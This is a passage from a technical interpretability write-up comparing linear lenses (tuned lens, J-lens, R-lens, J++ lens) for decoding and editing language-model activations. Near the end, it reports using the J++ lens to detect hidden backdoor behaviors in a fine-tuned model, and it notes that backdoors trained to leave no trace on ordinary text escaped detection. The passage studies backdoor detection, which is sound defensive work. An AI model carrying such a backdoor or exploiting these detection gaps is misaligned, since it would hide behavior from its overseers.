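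The logit lens has a large constant error, so adding a constant can improve it a lot. Belrose and colleagues compared the lens's average token distribution over text with the final layer's. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two diverged by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the divergence between the average final outputs of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters was 0.0068 bits. Correcting the average frequencies improves agreement with the output on almost every prompt without extracting any information from the activation.

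This explains why b is useful, but not why A stays near the identity. If early activations contain little linear information about the final state, the best regression map should be close to zero. The training procedure is a likely reason, since A starts at the identity and has only 250 steps to move away, with a learning rate that falls linearly to zero and a weight decay of 10⁻³. According to *LatentLens* (2026), a paper on decoding the visual tokens of models that process images, this decay pulls the map towards the identity. That is true if the software stores A as I + B and applies the decay to B, but decay applied to A itself would pull it towards zero.

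The decay is too weak to account for much of the effect. *LatentLens* uses the same recipe, with a learning rate of 0.1 and momentum of 0.9. Momentum accumulates steps in the same direction, so the effective rate is about 1. This rate declines linearly over 250 steps, so the rates add up to 125, and multiplying by the decay of 0.001 gives 0.125. Unopposed, the decay would multiply B by e^(−0.125), shrinking it by about 12 percent. The reduction would reach 71 percent only if the learning rate were 1.0 before momentum multiplied it tenfold.

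The results in *LatentLens* also suggest that the pull is weak. On a model that combines OLMo with the image encoder CLIP, the tuned lens made some early layers easier to interpret, but in layers 24 to 31 the share of interpretable visual tokens fell by 31 to 44 percentage points. The starting point and the decay did not keep the later maps from drifting. Only one of the four models tested did better on average with the tuned lens than with the logit lens, improving from 7.1 to 8.9 percent. The other three did worse.

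The short training may matter more than the decay. With a squared-error loss, each step of gradient descent changes the map by η(C − WΣ), where η is the step size. In a direction with variance τ², this multiplies the distance to the unpenalized regression map by 1 − ητ². After k steps from the identity, the weight on the identity is therefore

(1 − ητ²)^k

With the variances of 100, 1 and 0.01 from the earlier example, η = 0.01 and 250 steps, the map reaches the regression solution after one step in the strongest direction. It retains 8 percent of the identity in the middle direction and 98 percent in the weakest. A much larger step size would not help, because the strongest direction diverges above 0.02. Stopping early therefore has nearly the same effect as ridge towards the identity, without an explicit penalty. The tuned lens uses a different loss and limits the size of each step, so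 these figures do not apply to it, but it should still learn slowest in the directions that vary least. The constant b is learned quickly, because a shared error in token frequencies pushes it the same way on most inputs.

The map need not be close to the identity in early layers. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) studies small models that apply the same layers repeatedly, and limits the lens to the identity plus an update of rank 16, 32 or 64. Changing the rank made almost no difference at the final layer but changed the early readouts, so the linear part of the map affects what a lens can read there. But these models had only 192 dimensions and may behave differently from Sonnet 4.5.

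Retraining the tuned lens from another starting point, such as A = 0, would show how much of its early behavior comes from the initialization. If A moves to the identity, the text supports that map. If A stays near zero and the output agreement is just as good, the identity was left over from the initialization, and the lens can match the output without decoding the activation.

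## Does discarding weak directions help, in reading and in editing?

Ridge shrinks directions gradually, whereas truncated SVD either keeps a direction whole or drops it. When reading with J, the reason to truncate is that small singular values in the estimated matrix may be mostly sampling noise. Editing gives a further reason, because some edits invert a Jacobian, which makes its weakest directions the strongest.

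### Where to cut

Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, derived the best cutoff for a large matrix of low rank whose entries all contain independent noise with the same standard deviation s. For a square matrix with d rows, it is

(4/√3) √d s ≈ 2.309 √d s

With d = 1,024 and s = 0.01, √d s is 0.32 and the cutoff is about 0.74. The noise alone produces singular values up to about 2√d s, or 0.64. The rule therefore discards components with singular values between 0.64 and 0.74, even though they probably contain some signal.

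The reason is that noise changes the directions of a component as well as its size. Let x be a true singular value, measured in units of √d s. By standard results in random matrix theory, if x is greater than 1, it appears in the noisy matrix as x + 1/x. The estimated input and output directions each make an angle with the true ones, and the product of the two cosines is 1 − 1/x². Discarding the component leaves a squared error of x². Keeping it leaves

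(x + 1/x)² + x² − 2x(x + 1/x)(1 − 1/x²)

which is smaller than x² only if x² is greater than 3. At the break-even point, x = √3, the component appears with a singular value of 4/√3. In the example, this means that a true singular value of 0.55 appears as 0.74, and keeping it does as much harm as good.

The cutoff also does better than truncating at the true rank would, if that rank were known. Its worst-case squared error is three fifths as large. Gavish and Donoho found in simulations that the improvement can be substantial for weak or moderate signals, even with fairly small matrices.

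### Why gradient noise does not fit the rule

The theory assumes independent errors of equal size with a finite fourth moment, which rules out very heavy tails. Averaging over many prompts makes each entry of J more nearly Gaussian, provided its variance is finite, so heavy tails matter less as the sample grows. Correlation between entries is a more serious problem, because averaging doesn't remove it.

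Suppose one prompt out of 1,000 has an unusual Jacobian, a rank-one matrix whose entries are all 1 or −1. It changes each entry of the average by only 0.001, a tenth of the noise in the example above. But because the matrix has rank one, these changes form a single component with a singular value of 1,024/1,000, or about 1.02. This is well above the cutoff of 0.74, so truncation would keep a component that comes from one prompt and might discard a weaker effect that appears in all of them.

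Splitting the text in half can expose such a component without assuming anything about correlations within a half. The directions uᵢ and vᵢ come from the first half's estimate, J_A, and the gain along them is then estimated from the second half as uᵢᵀJ_B vᵢ. The errors in J_B are independent of the choice of directions, so this estimate equals the true gain on average. A component that arose by chance from one prompt in the first half would have a gain near zero in the second.

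When the noise level is unknown, Gavish and Donoho recommend a cutoff of 2.858 times the median singular value. This works if most singular values come from noise, which is unlikely for J. In the earlier invented matrix, ten of the 1,024 singular values are 10 and nearly all the others are 1. The median is 1, so the rule keeps only the ten strongest directions, even if the matrix contains no noise.

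### The residual path

Many singular values of J may be close to 1 because of the residual path. Truncating J gives different results from truncating J − I, which contains only the later layers' effects. In the table's example, J multiplies three directions by 10, 1 and 0.1, and truncation keeps only one component.

| Gain in J | After truncating J | After truncating J − I and adding I back |
|---|---|---|
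| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

Truncating J removes the second direction, which the model passes to the output intact. Truncating J − I preserves that direction but restores the third, which the later layers had almost erased, to full strength. If no components are kept, the first method returns zero for every input and the second returns the logit lens. The two methods therefore have the same targets, zero and the identity, as the two forms of ridge regression.

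Gavish and Donoho's rule suits J − I better than J. Subtracting the identity adds no noise, because the identity is known exactly, and what remains is more likely to have low rank. The rule would also treat erasure as a real effect. In the example, the third direction has a gain of −0.9 in J − I, and its absolute value is above the cutoff of 0.74.

If J averages over later positions instead of summing, the identity has a weight of only 1/64.5 for 128-token sequences, so subtracting a full identity would introduce a large error. Ostrow and colleagues define J using only positions after the nudge, so there is no residual path to subtract.

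### A weak direction can matter to the model

Even without sampling noise, a small singular value of J doesn't mean the model ignores the corresponding direction. In one toy experiment, Ostrow and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to predict tokens that depend on three hidden variables. For some variables, a visible key determines whether a token shows the variable's true state or the opposite one. To predict accurately, the model has to read the key and reverse the evidence when necessary.

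If the key reverses the evidence half the time, the positive and negative slopes cancel in the average. J then has zero gain for that variable in the ideal predictor, even though the predictor needs it. The cancellation was incomplete in the trained transformer, but J still ranked the three variables in the order the theory predicted. The variable that flips most often ranked last, so truncation would discard it first. In another experiment, the variables that changed fastest from token to token ranked last.

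Truncation also affects which words a readout can distinguish. If a researcher keeps k components, k numbers determine every vocabulary word's score, apart from the common scale that normalization sets. Two words that differ only along the discarded output directions get equal scores on every prompt. For example, the strong directions might indicate that an activation is about a planet, while only a weak one distinguishes "Mars" from "Venus".

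How much a component contributes to Jh also depends on the activations. Its average squared contribution is σᵢ² times the average squared size of h along vᵢ. A direction with a gain of 0.5 and an average squared size of 100 contributes 25, while one with a gain of 3 and an average squared size of 1 contributes 9. Ordinary truncation would discard the first and keep the second. Zero Sum SVD, a method for compressing language models (Abbasi, Thrash and colleagues, 2026), addresses a similar problem. It rescales activations to have equal variance in every direction before selecting components and also estimates how each component affects the model's loss.

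For J, truncation can account for the activations without inverting Σ. If h has mean zero, the covariance of Jh is JΣJᵀ. Projecting Jh onto the top k eigenvectors of this covariance gives the rank-k map with the smallest average squared error relative to the full J. This preserves the J-lens's typical output but favors directions that vary a lot. An outlier coordinate with 1,900 times the usual variance could take up one of the k directions without carrying much meaning.

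### What tests of low-rank readouts exist?

No published study appears to have tested whether truncating J makes the J-lens more faithful on a language model, as measured by output agreement, recovery of intermediate concepts or causal effect. Published ranks of J come from measurements of its spectrum, which don't show whether truncation improves faithfulness. Yan and colleagues report better recovery of intermediate concepts after discarding weak terms, but these terms are pairs of token positions, discarded before averaging, rather than directions of J.

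The GPT-2 medium results suggest that truncation would do harm in that model, because it would keep the dominant grammar and punctuation directions at full strength while removing the weaker directions that compete with them.

The closest positive result comes from image processing. *JLD* (2026) uses the Jacobian of a vision encoder, a network that turns images into vectors, to measure how different two images look to people. The correlation with human scores on development data reached 0.913 with 64 of the encoder's 384 directions, compared with 0.782 with all 384. Choosing directions by how much the features vary, rather than by how strongly the directions affect the encoder's output, gave at most 0.883.

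This result is only partly relevant to the J-lens. The method gives every retained direction the same weight, so keeping all 384 should leave the features unchanged. The score of 0.782 would then be the score for features without a lens, not with a full-rank one. The comparison does show that the Jacobian can identify useful directions. Equal weights also agreed better with human scores than sensitivity-based weights did, which is evidence against ordinary truncated SVD, since it keeps the original weights.

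The best evidence from language models comes from the average Jacobians that Hernandez and colleagues computed for single relations. They varied the rank of these maps in GPT-J, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions. Agreement with the model's answers improved up to a rank of about 256 and then stayed stable, so the weaker components neither helped nor harmed the readout. We would expect this of a forward map, since a component with a tiny gain adds almost nothing to the result.

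### Inverting a relation map

Hernandez and colleagues used the same maps for editing, aiming to change the activation for Miles Davis so that the model would say he plays the guitar. Performance began to decline above a rank of about 256.

1. Run the model on Miles Davis and record the activation h at his name and the final state y.
2. Run it on Cat Stevens, who plays the guitar, and record the final state y′.
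3. Find the change in h that should turn y into y′. If J_r is the average Jacobian for the relation, this is Δh = J_r⁻¹(y′ − y).
4. Add Δh to the activation for Miles Davis and let the model continue.

Step 3 is a classic inverse problem. Suppose J_r has gains of 10, 1 and 0.01, and the desired change in the output is (1, 1, 0). Inverting J_r divides each component by its gain, so an error of 0.05 in the third direction turns the edit into (0.1, 1, 5). The third component is entirely error, yet it makes up 96 percent of the edit's squared length. Hernandez and colleagues therefore invert only the largest singular values and set the other components of the edit to zero, which gives (0.1, 1, 0) in this example.

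Besides reducing the effect of noise, truncating here limits the size of the edit. Even if the gain of 0.01 were exact and the desired change real, producing that change would take a very large step. A Jacobian describes small changes, and the network may respond differently to a large one. Discarding weak directions keeps the edit closer to the range where the linear approximation holds.

For each relation, Hernandez and colleagues chose the combination of rank and layer that gave the most successful edits. They counted an edit as successful if the first token of the new answer became the model's top prediction. The average success rate on GPT-J was 0.81, with a standard deviation of 0.22. The rate was about 0.94 for capital cities but below 0.6 for occupations. For selected relations, Hernandez and colleagues found that the edits worked about as well as replacing the whole activation with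 that of the other subject, which they treat as an upper bound.

These results are good evidence that a truncated inverse can find directions with causal effects. They don't show which rank would work for a new relation, because the search chose the rank using the outcome being measured. Counting only the first token also makes some successes ambiguous. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found that when the question was where a person had studied, OLMo 3 7B's predicted first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people. An edit meant to replace one university whose name starts with "University" with another could count as a success without changing the answer.

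Later research has focused on when relation maps decode well rather than on their inverses. In Rohweder and colleagues' tests, a map for capital cities matched OLMo's answer 87.5 percent of the time, but a map for people's fathers matched only 7.5 percent. They then computed Jacobians with the neutral prompt "is known for" instead of a prompt for a particular relation. Across 28 relations, the relation maps tended to do better when this neutral readout ranked the model's answers higher (rank correlation 0.74). They conclude that a map's success depends largely on what the subject's activation already contains.

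The same may be true of edits, since readout agreement and edit success correlated at 0.84 across relations on GPT-J. If so, choosing a better rank would help most where the activation already contains the fact in a usable form.

### Swapping two concepts

The J-lens edit that exchanges "spider" for "ant" also involves an inverse, but of a much smaller matrix. Let v_s and v_t be the J-lens vectors for the source and target words, and let V be the matrix with these two columns. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the pseudoinverse of V to find the coordinates a and b for which a·v_s + b·v_t comes closest to h. The edit exchanges the two coordinates and leaves the rest of h alone:

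h_new = h − (a − b)(v_s − v_t)

If the vectors have equal length, this simplifies. Let ℓ be their length and c the cosine of the angle between them. The least-squares conditions are

⟨v_s, h⟩ = ℓ²(a + cb) and ⟨v_t, h⟩ = ℓ²(ca + b)

Subtracting the second from the first gives ⟨v_s − v_t, h⟩ = ℓ²(1 − c)(a − b). The squared length of v_s − v_t is 2ℓ²(1 − c), so if e is the unit vector along v_s − v_t, the edit becomes

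h_new = h − 2⟨e, h⟩e

This is a reflection, which reverses the component of h along the difference between the two vectors and preserves the length of h. For example, with v_s = (1, 0) and v_t = (0, 1), it turns (3, 1) into (1, 3). The edit is at most twice as long as h, even if a and b are huge, because their large values cancel.

The bound requires v_s and v_t to have the same length. For example, if v_s = (1, 0) and v_t = (1.1, 0.01), the swap turns an activation of (0, 1) into (−21, −1.1). Scaling both vectors to the same length before the swap prevents this growth.

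The edit's direction can still be unreliable when the vectors nearly coincide. The singular values of V are ℓ√(1 + c) and ℓ√(1 − c), so its condition number is √((1 + c)/(1 − c)), or 14 when the cosine is 0.99. At that cosine, the difference between the vectors is only 14 percent as long as either vector. If each vector has an independent error of 2 percent, the difference has an error of 20 percent.

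The errors in v_s and v_t aren't independent, because both vectors come from the same J. If we ignore the gains of the final normalization, v_s − v_t = Jᵀ(w_s − w_t), where w_s and w_t are the words' rows in the unembedding matrix. If those rows are also close together, much of the error in J cancels. The difference is unreliable when the rows are far apart but Jᵀ shrinks their difference almost to zero. This is most likely in early layers, where the J-lens vectors lie in a small subspace.

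Regularizing this inverse does not correct the edit's direction, because v_s − v_t is itself the weak direction of V whenever the cosine between the two vectors is positive. Ridge would therefore shorten the edit without turning it, and truncated SVD would set a equal to b and cancel the edit. For a relation map, the weakest directions contain mostly error, but here the weak direction is the whole edit. A more accurate J would improve the edit, and so would a target word whose vector is further from the source's.

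### What limits swaps in practice

The published results suggest that many swaps fail for reasons other than conditioning. On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate concept, swaps changed the answer as intended in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In another test, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged countries, months, animals and number words in 16 types of question. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling its strength raised that to 101.

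Failures were most common when the activation had little similarity to the source word's vector before the edit. The reflection formula partly explains this. The edit has length 2|⟨e, h⟩|, so reversing the difference between two concepts barely changes an activation that contains little of either. Doubling the strength doubles the edit's length, but 91 trials still failed, so the size of the edit can't be the whole explanation. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the representations that the J-lens finds, or represent them along directions that don't match the vectors for number words.

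Whether a swap works also depends on the layer. *MicroLens* (2026) tested swaps on Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model. For a prompt that asks for the opposite of "undue", replacing "undue" with "rural" produced "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20. At layer 12, the J-lens decoded both words as formatting tokens and the swap failed. From layer 21 on, the swap had no effect because information about the original word had already reached later positions. No layer worked for "comfortable" and "unfold", because the J-lens first ranked "comfortable" in its top five at layer 23, too late for any regularization of V to make the edit work.

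### Listing the concepts in an activation

To list the concepts in an activation, Gurnee and colleagues choose weights cᵢ for the J-lens vectors vᵢ that minimize

‖h − Σ cᵢvᵢ‖²

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, no weight is negative and at most k weights are nonzero. Without these constraints, infinitely many sets of weights could reproduce h exactly.

The sign constraint prevents large weights from canceling. For example, with vectors (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) and an activation of (0, 1), the exact solution without the constraint has weights of −10 and 10. With the constraint, the weights are 0 and about 0.1. The constrained fit is poor, but it doesn't assign large weights to two concepts when the activation resembles neither.

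Gurnee and colleagues can't try every possible set of 25 words, so they use gradient pursuit, a step-by-step approximation. It selects the vector that best matches what remains of the activation, adjusts the weights of all the vectors selected so far, subtracts their weighted sum from the activation and repeats. Once it has selected a word, it may leave out near-synonyms. Suppose the unit vectors for "big" and "large" have a cosine of 0.99, and their scores with the activation are 1.00 and 0.98. Removing the component along "big" lowers the score of "large" to 0.98 − 0.99, or −0.01, so the procedure can't select "large" at that point. The second-ranked word in an ordinary J-lens readout can therefore be missing from the list. This reduces redundancy, but a missing word is not evidence that the concept is absent.

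The same procedure can decode a direction instead of an activation. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses it alongside a simple ranking of all tokens, and reports the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The lowest-scoring tokens are useful because the procedure's sign constraint leaves out words that a direction makes less likely.

Gurnee and colleagues call the limit k "somewhat arbitrary" and vary it between experiments, but their usual maximum of 25 has some empirical basis. They added J-lens vectors until the next one improved the fit less than a vector from an equally large random set would. The median stopping point in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5 was about 25, but it varied between contexts, so a fixed limit of 25 will add spurious words at some positions and omit real ones at others.

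The comparison with random vectors is necessary because a large vocabulary always contains some good matches by chance. Among 50,000 random directions in 1,024 dimensions, the best match to a given activation accounts for nearly 2 percent of its squared length. Using the median number of vectors at each layer, Gurnee and colleagues found that J-lens vectors explained at most 10 percent more of the variance than random ones.

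The listed concepts matter despite their small share. For 90 questions with an unstated intermediate concept, researchers built a vector for each concept from the model's average activations, without using the J-lens. They then split each vector into a combination of 25 J-lens vectors, which typically explained 10 to 15 percent of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-lens part changed the answer as intended in 61 percent of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 28 percent. The remainder's success rate fell to 6 percent when they also held the concept's J-lens coordinates at their original values.

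Part of this advantage is expected, because J-lens vectors are by definition directions that affect the output. But the answer to each of these questions is a different word from the concept being swapped, so the result also shows that later layers use the concept to work out the answer. A method that kept only the directions with the most variance could easily have discarded that concept.

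## Is it better to clean the gradients than to penalize the finished map?

Ridge shrinkage and truncated SVD start from the finished matrix J, which averages thousands of separate slopes. Very different slopes can have the same average. In the earlier example with the flipped sign, the slopes for the second number cancel when averaged. The average would be the same if the later layers ignored that number on both prompts. A method that works on the individual slopes can distinguish these cases, but no penalty on J can, because J is identical in both.

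Researchers published three such methods within a few months of the J-lens. The R-lens changes how the software computes each slope, energy filtering discards most of the slopes before averaging, and the J++ lens sorts the slopes into groups and weights the groups.

### Changing the backward pass

The R-lens, introduced in August 2026, uses the same method as the J-lens but changes the backward pass. It borrows from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a network's output among its inputs so that the shares add up to the whole. Multiplying each input by its ordinary slope doesn't generally produce shares that add up to the output. For y = n² at n = 3, the slope is 6, so the slope times the input is 18, twice the output of 9.

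The changes affect the normalization at the start of each block and the gated feed-forward layer, which works within a single position. That layer computes two projections of the normalized activation, g and u, and multiplies SiLU(g) by u. Here SiLU(g) = g·σ(g), and σ(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−g)) lies between 0 and 1. The R-lens has three rules:

1. Treat the normalization factor r(z) as a constant.
2. Treat σ(g) as a constant, so that the slope of SiLU is simply σ(g). At g = −2 this gives 0.12, whereas the exact slope is −0.09.
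3. Halve the slope through each side of the product SiLU(g)·u, so that the two sides share the credit instead of each receiving all of it.

The R-lens leaves the gradients through attention unchanged. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward blocks, it also freezes the weights that select the blocks.

Let F(h) be the update that one feed-forward layer adds to its input h. F depends only on the normalized h, so lengthening h leaves F unchanged, and the exact slope matrix A satisfies Ah = 0. The layer's exact Jacobian, I + A, therefore maps h to itself, and h is what the logit lens would decode. Under the three rules, the modified slope matrix Ã satisfies Ãh = F(h), so (I + Ã)h = h + F(h), which is exactly the state after the layer.

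The J-lens combines many layers and applies slopes from other prompts to h, so it doesn't reduce to the logit lens. But the calculation suggests why exact slopes may work poorly for this readout. The lens multiplies J by the whole activation, and exact slopes ignore changes in the activation's length.

The drawback is that Ã no longer predicts how the output would respond to a small change in an activation. The R-lens instead estimates how much of the output comes from that activation.

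The third rule also resembles a penalty. With σ(g) fixed, it halves the feed-forward layer's entire slope but leaves the residual path at full strength. In the earlier example, each of 20 layers multiplies three directions by 1.1, 1 and 0.9. Halving every layer's update changes these factors to 1.05, 1 and 0.95, which lowers the ratio of the largest to the smallest gain after 20 layers from 55 to 7.4. Adding the identity to the finished matrix would lower it to a similar 6.9. Part of the R-lens's advantage could therefore come from shrinkage towards the identity. The published tests apply all three rules together, so they don't separate this effect from the others. A J-lens with only the feed-forward slopes halved would be a useful control.

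### How well the R-lens reads

The developers of the R-lens tested it on open models of several sizes with five types of prompt:

- factual questions that need two steps
- prompts in other languages for which the model uses English concepts internally
- passages that evoke an unnamed concept, such as fame
- misspelled words
- the first half of a rhyming couplet

The score is pass@10, the share of prompts on which the intended concept ranks among the top ten words at a given layer, averaged over layers and prompt types.

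The R-lens scored higher than the J-lens on every model except the smallest ordinary model and the smallest mixture-of-experts model. The gain increased with model size and was largest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them per token. This pattern fits the developers' explanation that errors build up as the gradient passes back through the layers, since larger models usually have more layers.

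In their examples, concepts appear much earlier with the R-lens than with the J-lens. At the word "sushi" in a question about a capital city, the R-lens lists "Japan" from layer 2 and the J-lens from layer 14. At "Jordan" in a sentence about the athlete's sport, "basketball" appears at layer 4 instead of layer 20. Averaging over layers gives the R-lens a higher score for finding a concept earlier, even though the J-lens usually finds the same concept in later layers. The scores therefore overstate the benefit to an investigator who only wants to know whether a concept occurs somewhere in the network. One exception is "Verona", where the R-lens ranks "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens ranks it below 1,000.

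The developers also trained classifiers to tell ten related concepts apart, such as ten athletes, and recorded the first layer at which accuracy reached 99 percent. Concepts appeared closer to that layer with the R-lens than with the J-lens. In these cases, then, the R-lens's early readouts reflect information that is already present in the model.

In the causal test, the developers sampled eight answers to each of 30 two-step questions both before and after removing the lens direction for the intermediate concept at the second-to-last token. Removing the R-lens direction lowered accuracy much more than removing the J-lens or logit-lens direction, except on the two smaller mixture-of-experts models when the removal covered only the first half of the layers. This suggests that the R-lens does more than improve the look of the word lists, though 30 questions is a small sample. Removing R-lens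 directions for unrelated words would show how much of the drop in accuracy is specific to the concept.

An independent comparison found no such advantage. *U-Space* uses lens directions for words expressing doubt and certainty to estimate whether a model's answer is wrong. It builds this measure for Qwen3.5-27B with the R-lens and again with the J-lens, both fitted on the same data. The two versions distinguish wrong from right answers about equally well across layers, and the R-lens is no better in the early layers.

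That comparison uses one model and one random seed, and its method may hide differences between the lenses. The method averages the directions of many doubt words, subtracts the average for certainty words, and reads a single position at the end of the model's reasoning. Averaging partly cancels the noise in individual word directions, and the subtraction cancels effects common to all the words. The null result is still useful to anyone measuring a broad property such as doubt, because cleaner single-word lists don't necessarily make such a measure more accurate.

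### Freezing attention as well

The R-lens holds normalization factors and part of the gating fixed but lets attention respond to a small change. Golden also holds attention fixed, extending an idea from image-denoising networks. Those networks have no constant terms, so for a given input, a single matrix reproduces the output exactly.

To see what freezing attention removes, suppose a later position divides its attention equally between two earlier positions with values 5 and 2. A nudge at the first position raises its value by 0.1 and its attention score by 0.4. The value path adds 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 to the output. The higher score raises the attention weight by about 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1, which adds another 0.1 × (5 − 2) = 0.3. Freezing attention keeps the 0.05 and drops the 0.3.

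If the second value were 8 instead of 2, the attention path would contribute −0.3. The sign of this contribution depends on the rest of the context, so the path is a plausible source of the noise that averaging is supposed to cancel. But the contribution is also a real effect, and some concepts may influence the output mainly by attracting attention. A lens computed with attention frozen would miss them. No published study appears to have measured whether freezing attention improves a J-lens. Golden's maps don't show whether it does, because each applies to a single prompt.

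### Keeping only the largest Jacobians

Energy filtering leaves the slopes unchanged but averages fewer of them. Yan and colleagues rank all pairs of source and target positions by the squared size of their Jacobian and keep only the top-ranked pairs. They tested this on Qwen3-8B with lenses fitted on 200 examples, using the R-lens's five types of prompt and a sixth about the order of operations. Their concept score is the number of combinations of layer and position at which an intermediate concept is among the top ten words.

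| Pairs in the average | All tasks | Two-step questions | Multilingual prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 18.71 | 16.58 | 40.07 |
| Largest 50 percent | 18.60 | 15.58 | 38.53 |
| Largest 20 percent | 22.14 | 16.35 | 48.40 |
| Largest 10 percent | 22.00 | 15.78 | 47.38 |
| Largest 1 percent | 16.45 | 13.26 | 31.56 |
| Same position only | 17.07 | 13.28 | 33.61 |
| Different positions only | 15.02 | 16.75 | 30.44 |

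Keeping the largest 20 percent raises the overall score by 18 percent, with multilingual prompts contributing the largest share of the gain. Filtering doesn't help on two-step questions such as the Mars prompt, where leaving out the same-position pairs gives the best result. Across all tasks, however, using only those pairs gives 91 percent of the unfiltered score, although they make up just 1.6 percent of all pairs in a 128-token sequence. A weakness of the score is that it gives more credit to a lens that displays a concept at many irrelevant positions than to one that displays it only where the model uses it.

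The result is odd given the usual treatment of heavy tails. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tried leaving out prompts with unusually large Jacobians, whereas energy filtering keeps only the position pairs with the largest ones. The two approaches are compatible, though they can't both be reducing noise in the same way. A prompt can be atypical as a whole, and the strongest position pairs within ordinary prompts can still carry the useful signal.

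Yan and colleagues describe the discarded pairs as noise, but a simple calculation suggests they aren't. Suppose 20 pairs have Jacobians of size 10 and 80 have Jacobians of size 1. If the small ones point in random directions, their sum has a size of only about √80, or 9. The large ones would sum to about 45 if their directions were random too, and to 200 if they all pointed in the same direction. Removing small, random Jacobians hardly changes the average. Removing them matters if they point in the same direction, because their sum is then 80.

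So the filter probably works by removing a consistent effect, such as a weak influence on many distant positions. If so, it changes the quantity being estimated rather than reducing sampling noise. Ostrow and colleagues distinguish the size of an effect from its consistency. The filter selects only by size, so it would keep a large effect that differs between contexts.

Filtering also takes a lot of compute. The usual recipe sums over target positions before it runs the backward pass, so it never computes the Jacobians of individual pairs. Ranking and selecting pairs requires separate backward passes for each target position, up to 128 times as many for a 128-token sequence.

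### Weighting groups of positions

The J++ lens takes a more selective approach. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, say that some source positions contribute very noisy gradients, which corrupt an average that weights all positions equally. They sort the activations at each layer into clusters, average the Jacobians within each cluster, and combine the results:

J++ = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + w_EJ_E

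The backward pass uses the R-lens's rules. The clusters matter only during fitting, so the finished lens is still one matrix per layer and takes no more computation to apply than J.

Petrowitsch and colleagues report that there are eight clusters per layer and that the weights can be negative. The weights are trained on questions that the model answers correctly and that have a hidden intermediate step, such as how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. For that question, the fit favors weights that make the lens read out "heart". According to Ayonrinde and Lindsey, the learned weights mostly discard clusters with poor readouts.

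Discarding a cluster can reduce or increase the noise in the average Jacobian. Suppose eight clusters contain equal numbers of positions. Each position's Jacobian has a noise variance of 1 in seven of them and 100 in the eighth. Dropping the eighth lowers the variance of the average by a factor of nearly 12. If all eight were equally noisy, dropping one would raise the variance by a seventh, because less data would remain.

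The weights also change what the lens estimates. If each weight equaled its cluster's share of the positions, J++ would be the ordinary average, apart from the altered backward pass. Other weights make some kinds of text count more than others, and a negative weight subtracts a cluster's effects. For example, if J₁ contains content words and a punctuation effect while J₂ contains only the punctuation effect, then J₁ − J₂ leaves the content words. Truncating J could separate them from punctuation only if punctuation had its own singular directions.

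Weights can also prevent the cancellation in the example with the flipped sign. If the two prompts belong to different clusters, giving all the weight to the first preserves the second number. But the lens will then display that number with the wrong sign on prompts like the second one, because a single matrix can't be right for both clusters.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++ lens surfaces intermediate concepts more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens across their evaluations, but they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary. The J++ lens is fitted directly to surface these concepts, so results on similar questions are likely to overstate its reliability, although having only eight weights per layer limits how much it can memorize answers.

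In their backdoor experiments, Petrowitsch and colleagues test the lens on a different task, finding a word for the hidden behavior in the weight changes of a fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B. The J++ lens ranked such a word higher than the logit lens did in all 12 settings and higher than the J-lens did in 11. It placed the word in the top ten in 11 settings. It also seems less likely to raise the unrelated words that spoiled the J-lens's combined rankings.

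The J++ lens used 64 prompts and the J-lens 300, so more data can't explain the improvement. But the 12 settings are variants of five backdoors in one small model, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the clustering from that of the R-lens rules. The advantage also depends on what the lens decodes. The J++ lens gave mixed results when Petrowitsch and colleagues used it to decode differences between the two models' average activations on ordinary text. It could not recover backdoors trained to leave no trace on such text.

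Ayonrinde and Lindsey also filter spurious words out of the finished lists, which resembles deleting recurring words from the template lens's vocabulary. Filtering makes a list easier to read without changing the matrix, so the lens's directions for causal tests and edits stay the same. But it risks removing the right word, because a word that is spurious on most prompts may occasionally be correct.

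### What a spectral penalty can still do

The methods differ in what they have to work with and in which error they can reduce.

| Method | Input | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| R-lens | Modified slopes from all positions | Changes the quantity from response to contribution; may also reduce noise |
| Energy filtering | Exact slopes from the largest position pairs | Changes the quantity by favoring strong effects |
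| J++ lens | Modified slopes in weighted clusters | Tunes the quantity for concept recovery; reduces noise if the discarded clusters are noisy |
| J + λI | The finished J | Changes the quantity by blending in the logit lens |
| Truncated SVD | The finished J | Reduces noise in weak directions; adds bias where they hold signal |

None of the first three methods aims to reduce the bias, meaning the gap W − J, and the R-lens can widen it. In the earlier cubing example, W is 1 and J is 0.3. Cubing h multiplies it by h², and a rule like the one for SiLU would hold h² constant. Since h² is 1 on a tenth of the tokens and 0 on the rest, the modified average slope is 0.1, which is further from W than J is. If the R-lens still recovers more concepts, closeness to the best linear predictor is a poor guide to that kind of faithfulness.

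For recovering intermediate concepts, the evidence favors cleaning the gradients. Each of the three methods improved the average score in its developers' tests, and the J++ lens also did well on an independent task. No one seems to have published such a test of J + λI or of a truncated J, so the difference in evidence is partly due to how much researchers have tried each approach. Researchers could compare a blended or truncated J with the R-lens and the J++ lens on the same prompts using WorkspaceBench, a benchmark for such lenses that *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) recommends.

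Clean gradients don't make a matrix safe to invert. The R-lens and J++ matrices still come from finite samples and can have tiny singular values, so an edit that inverts one needs truncation as much as an edit that inverts J. A penalty is also the only option for someone who has a published J but lacks the hardware to rerun the backward passes. The penalty can then suppress weak directions that differ between two halves of the data, if the publisher released both halves.

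## How should the strength of a penalty be chosen?

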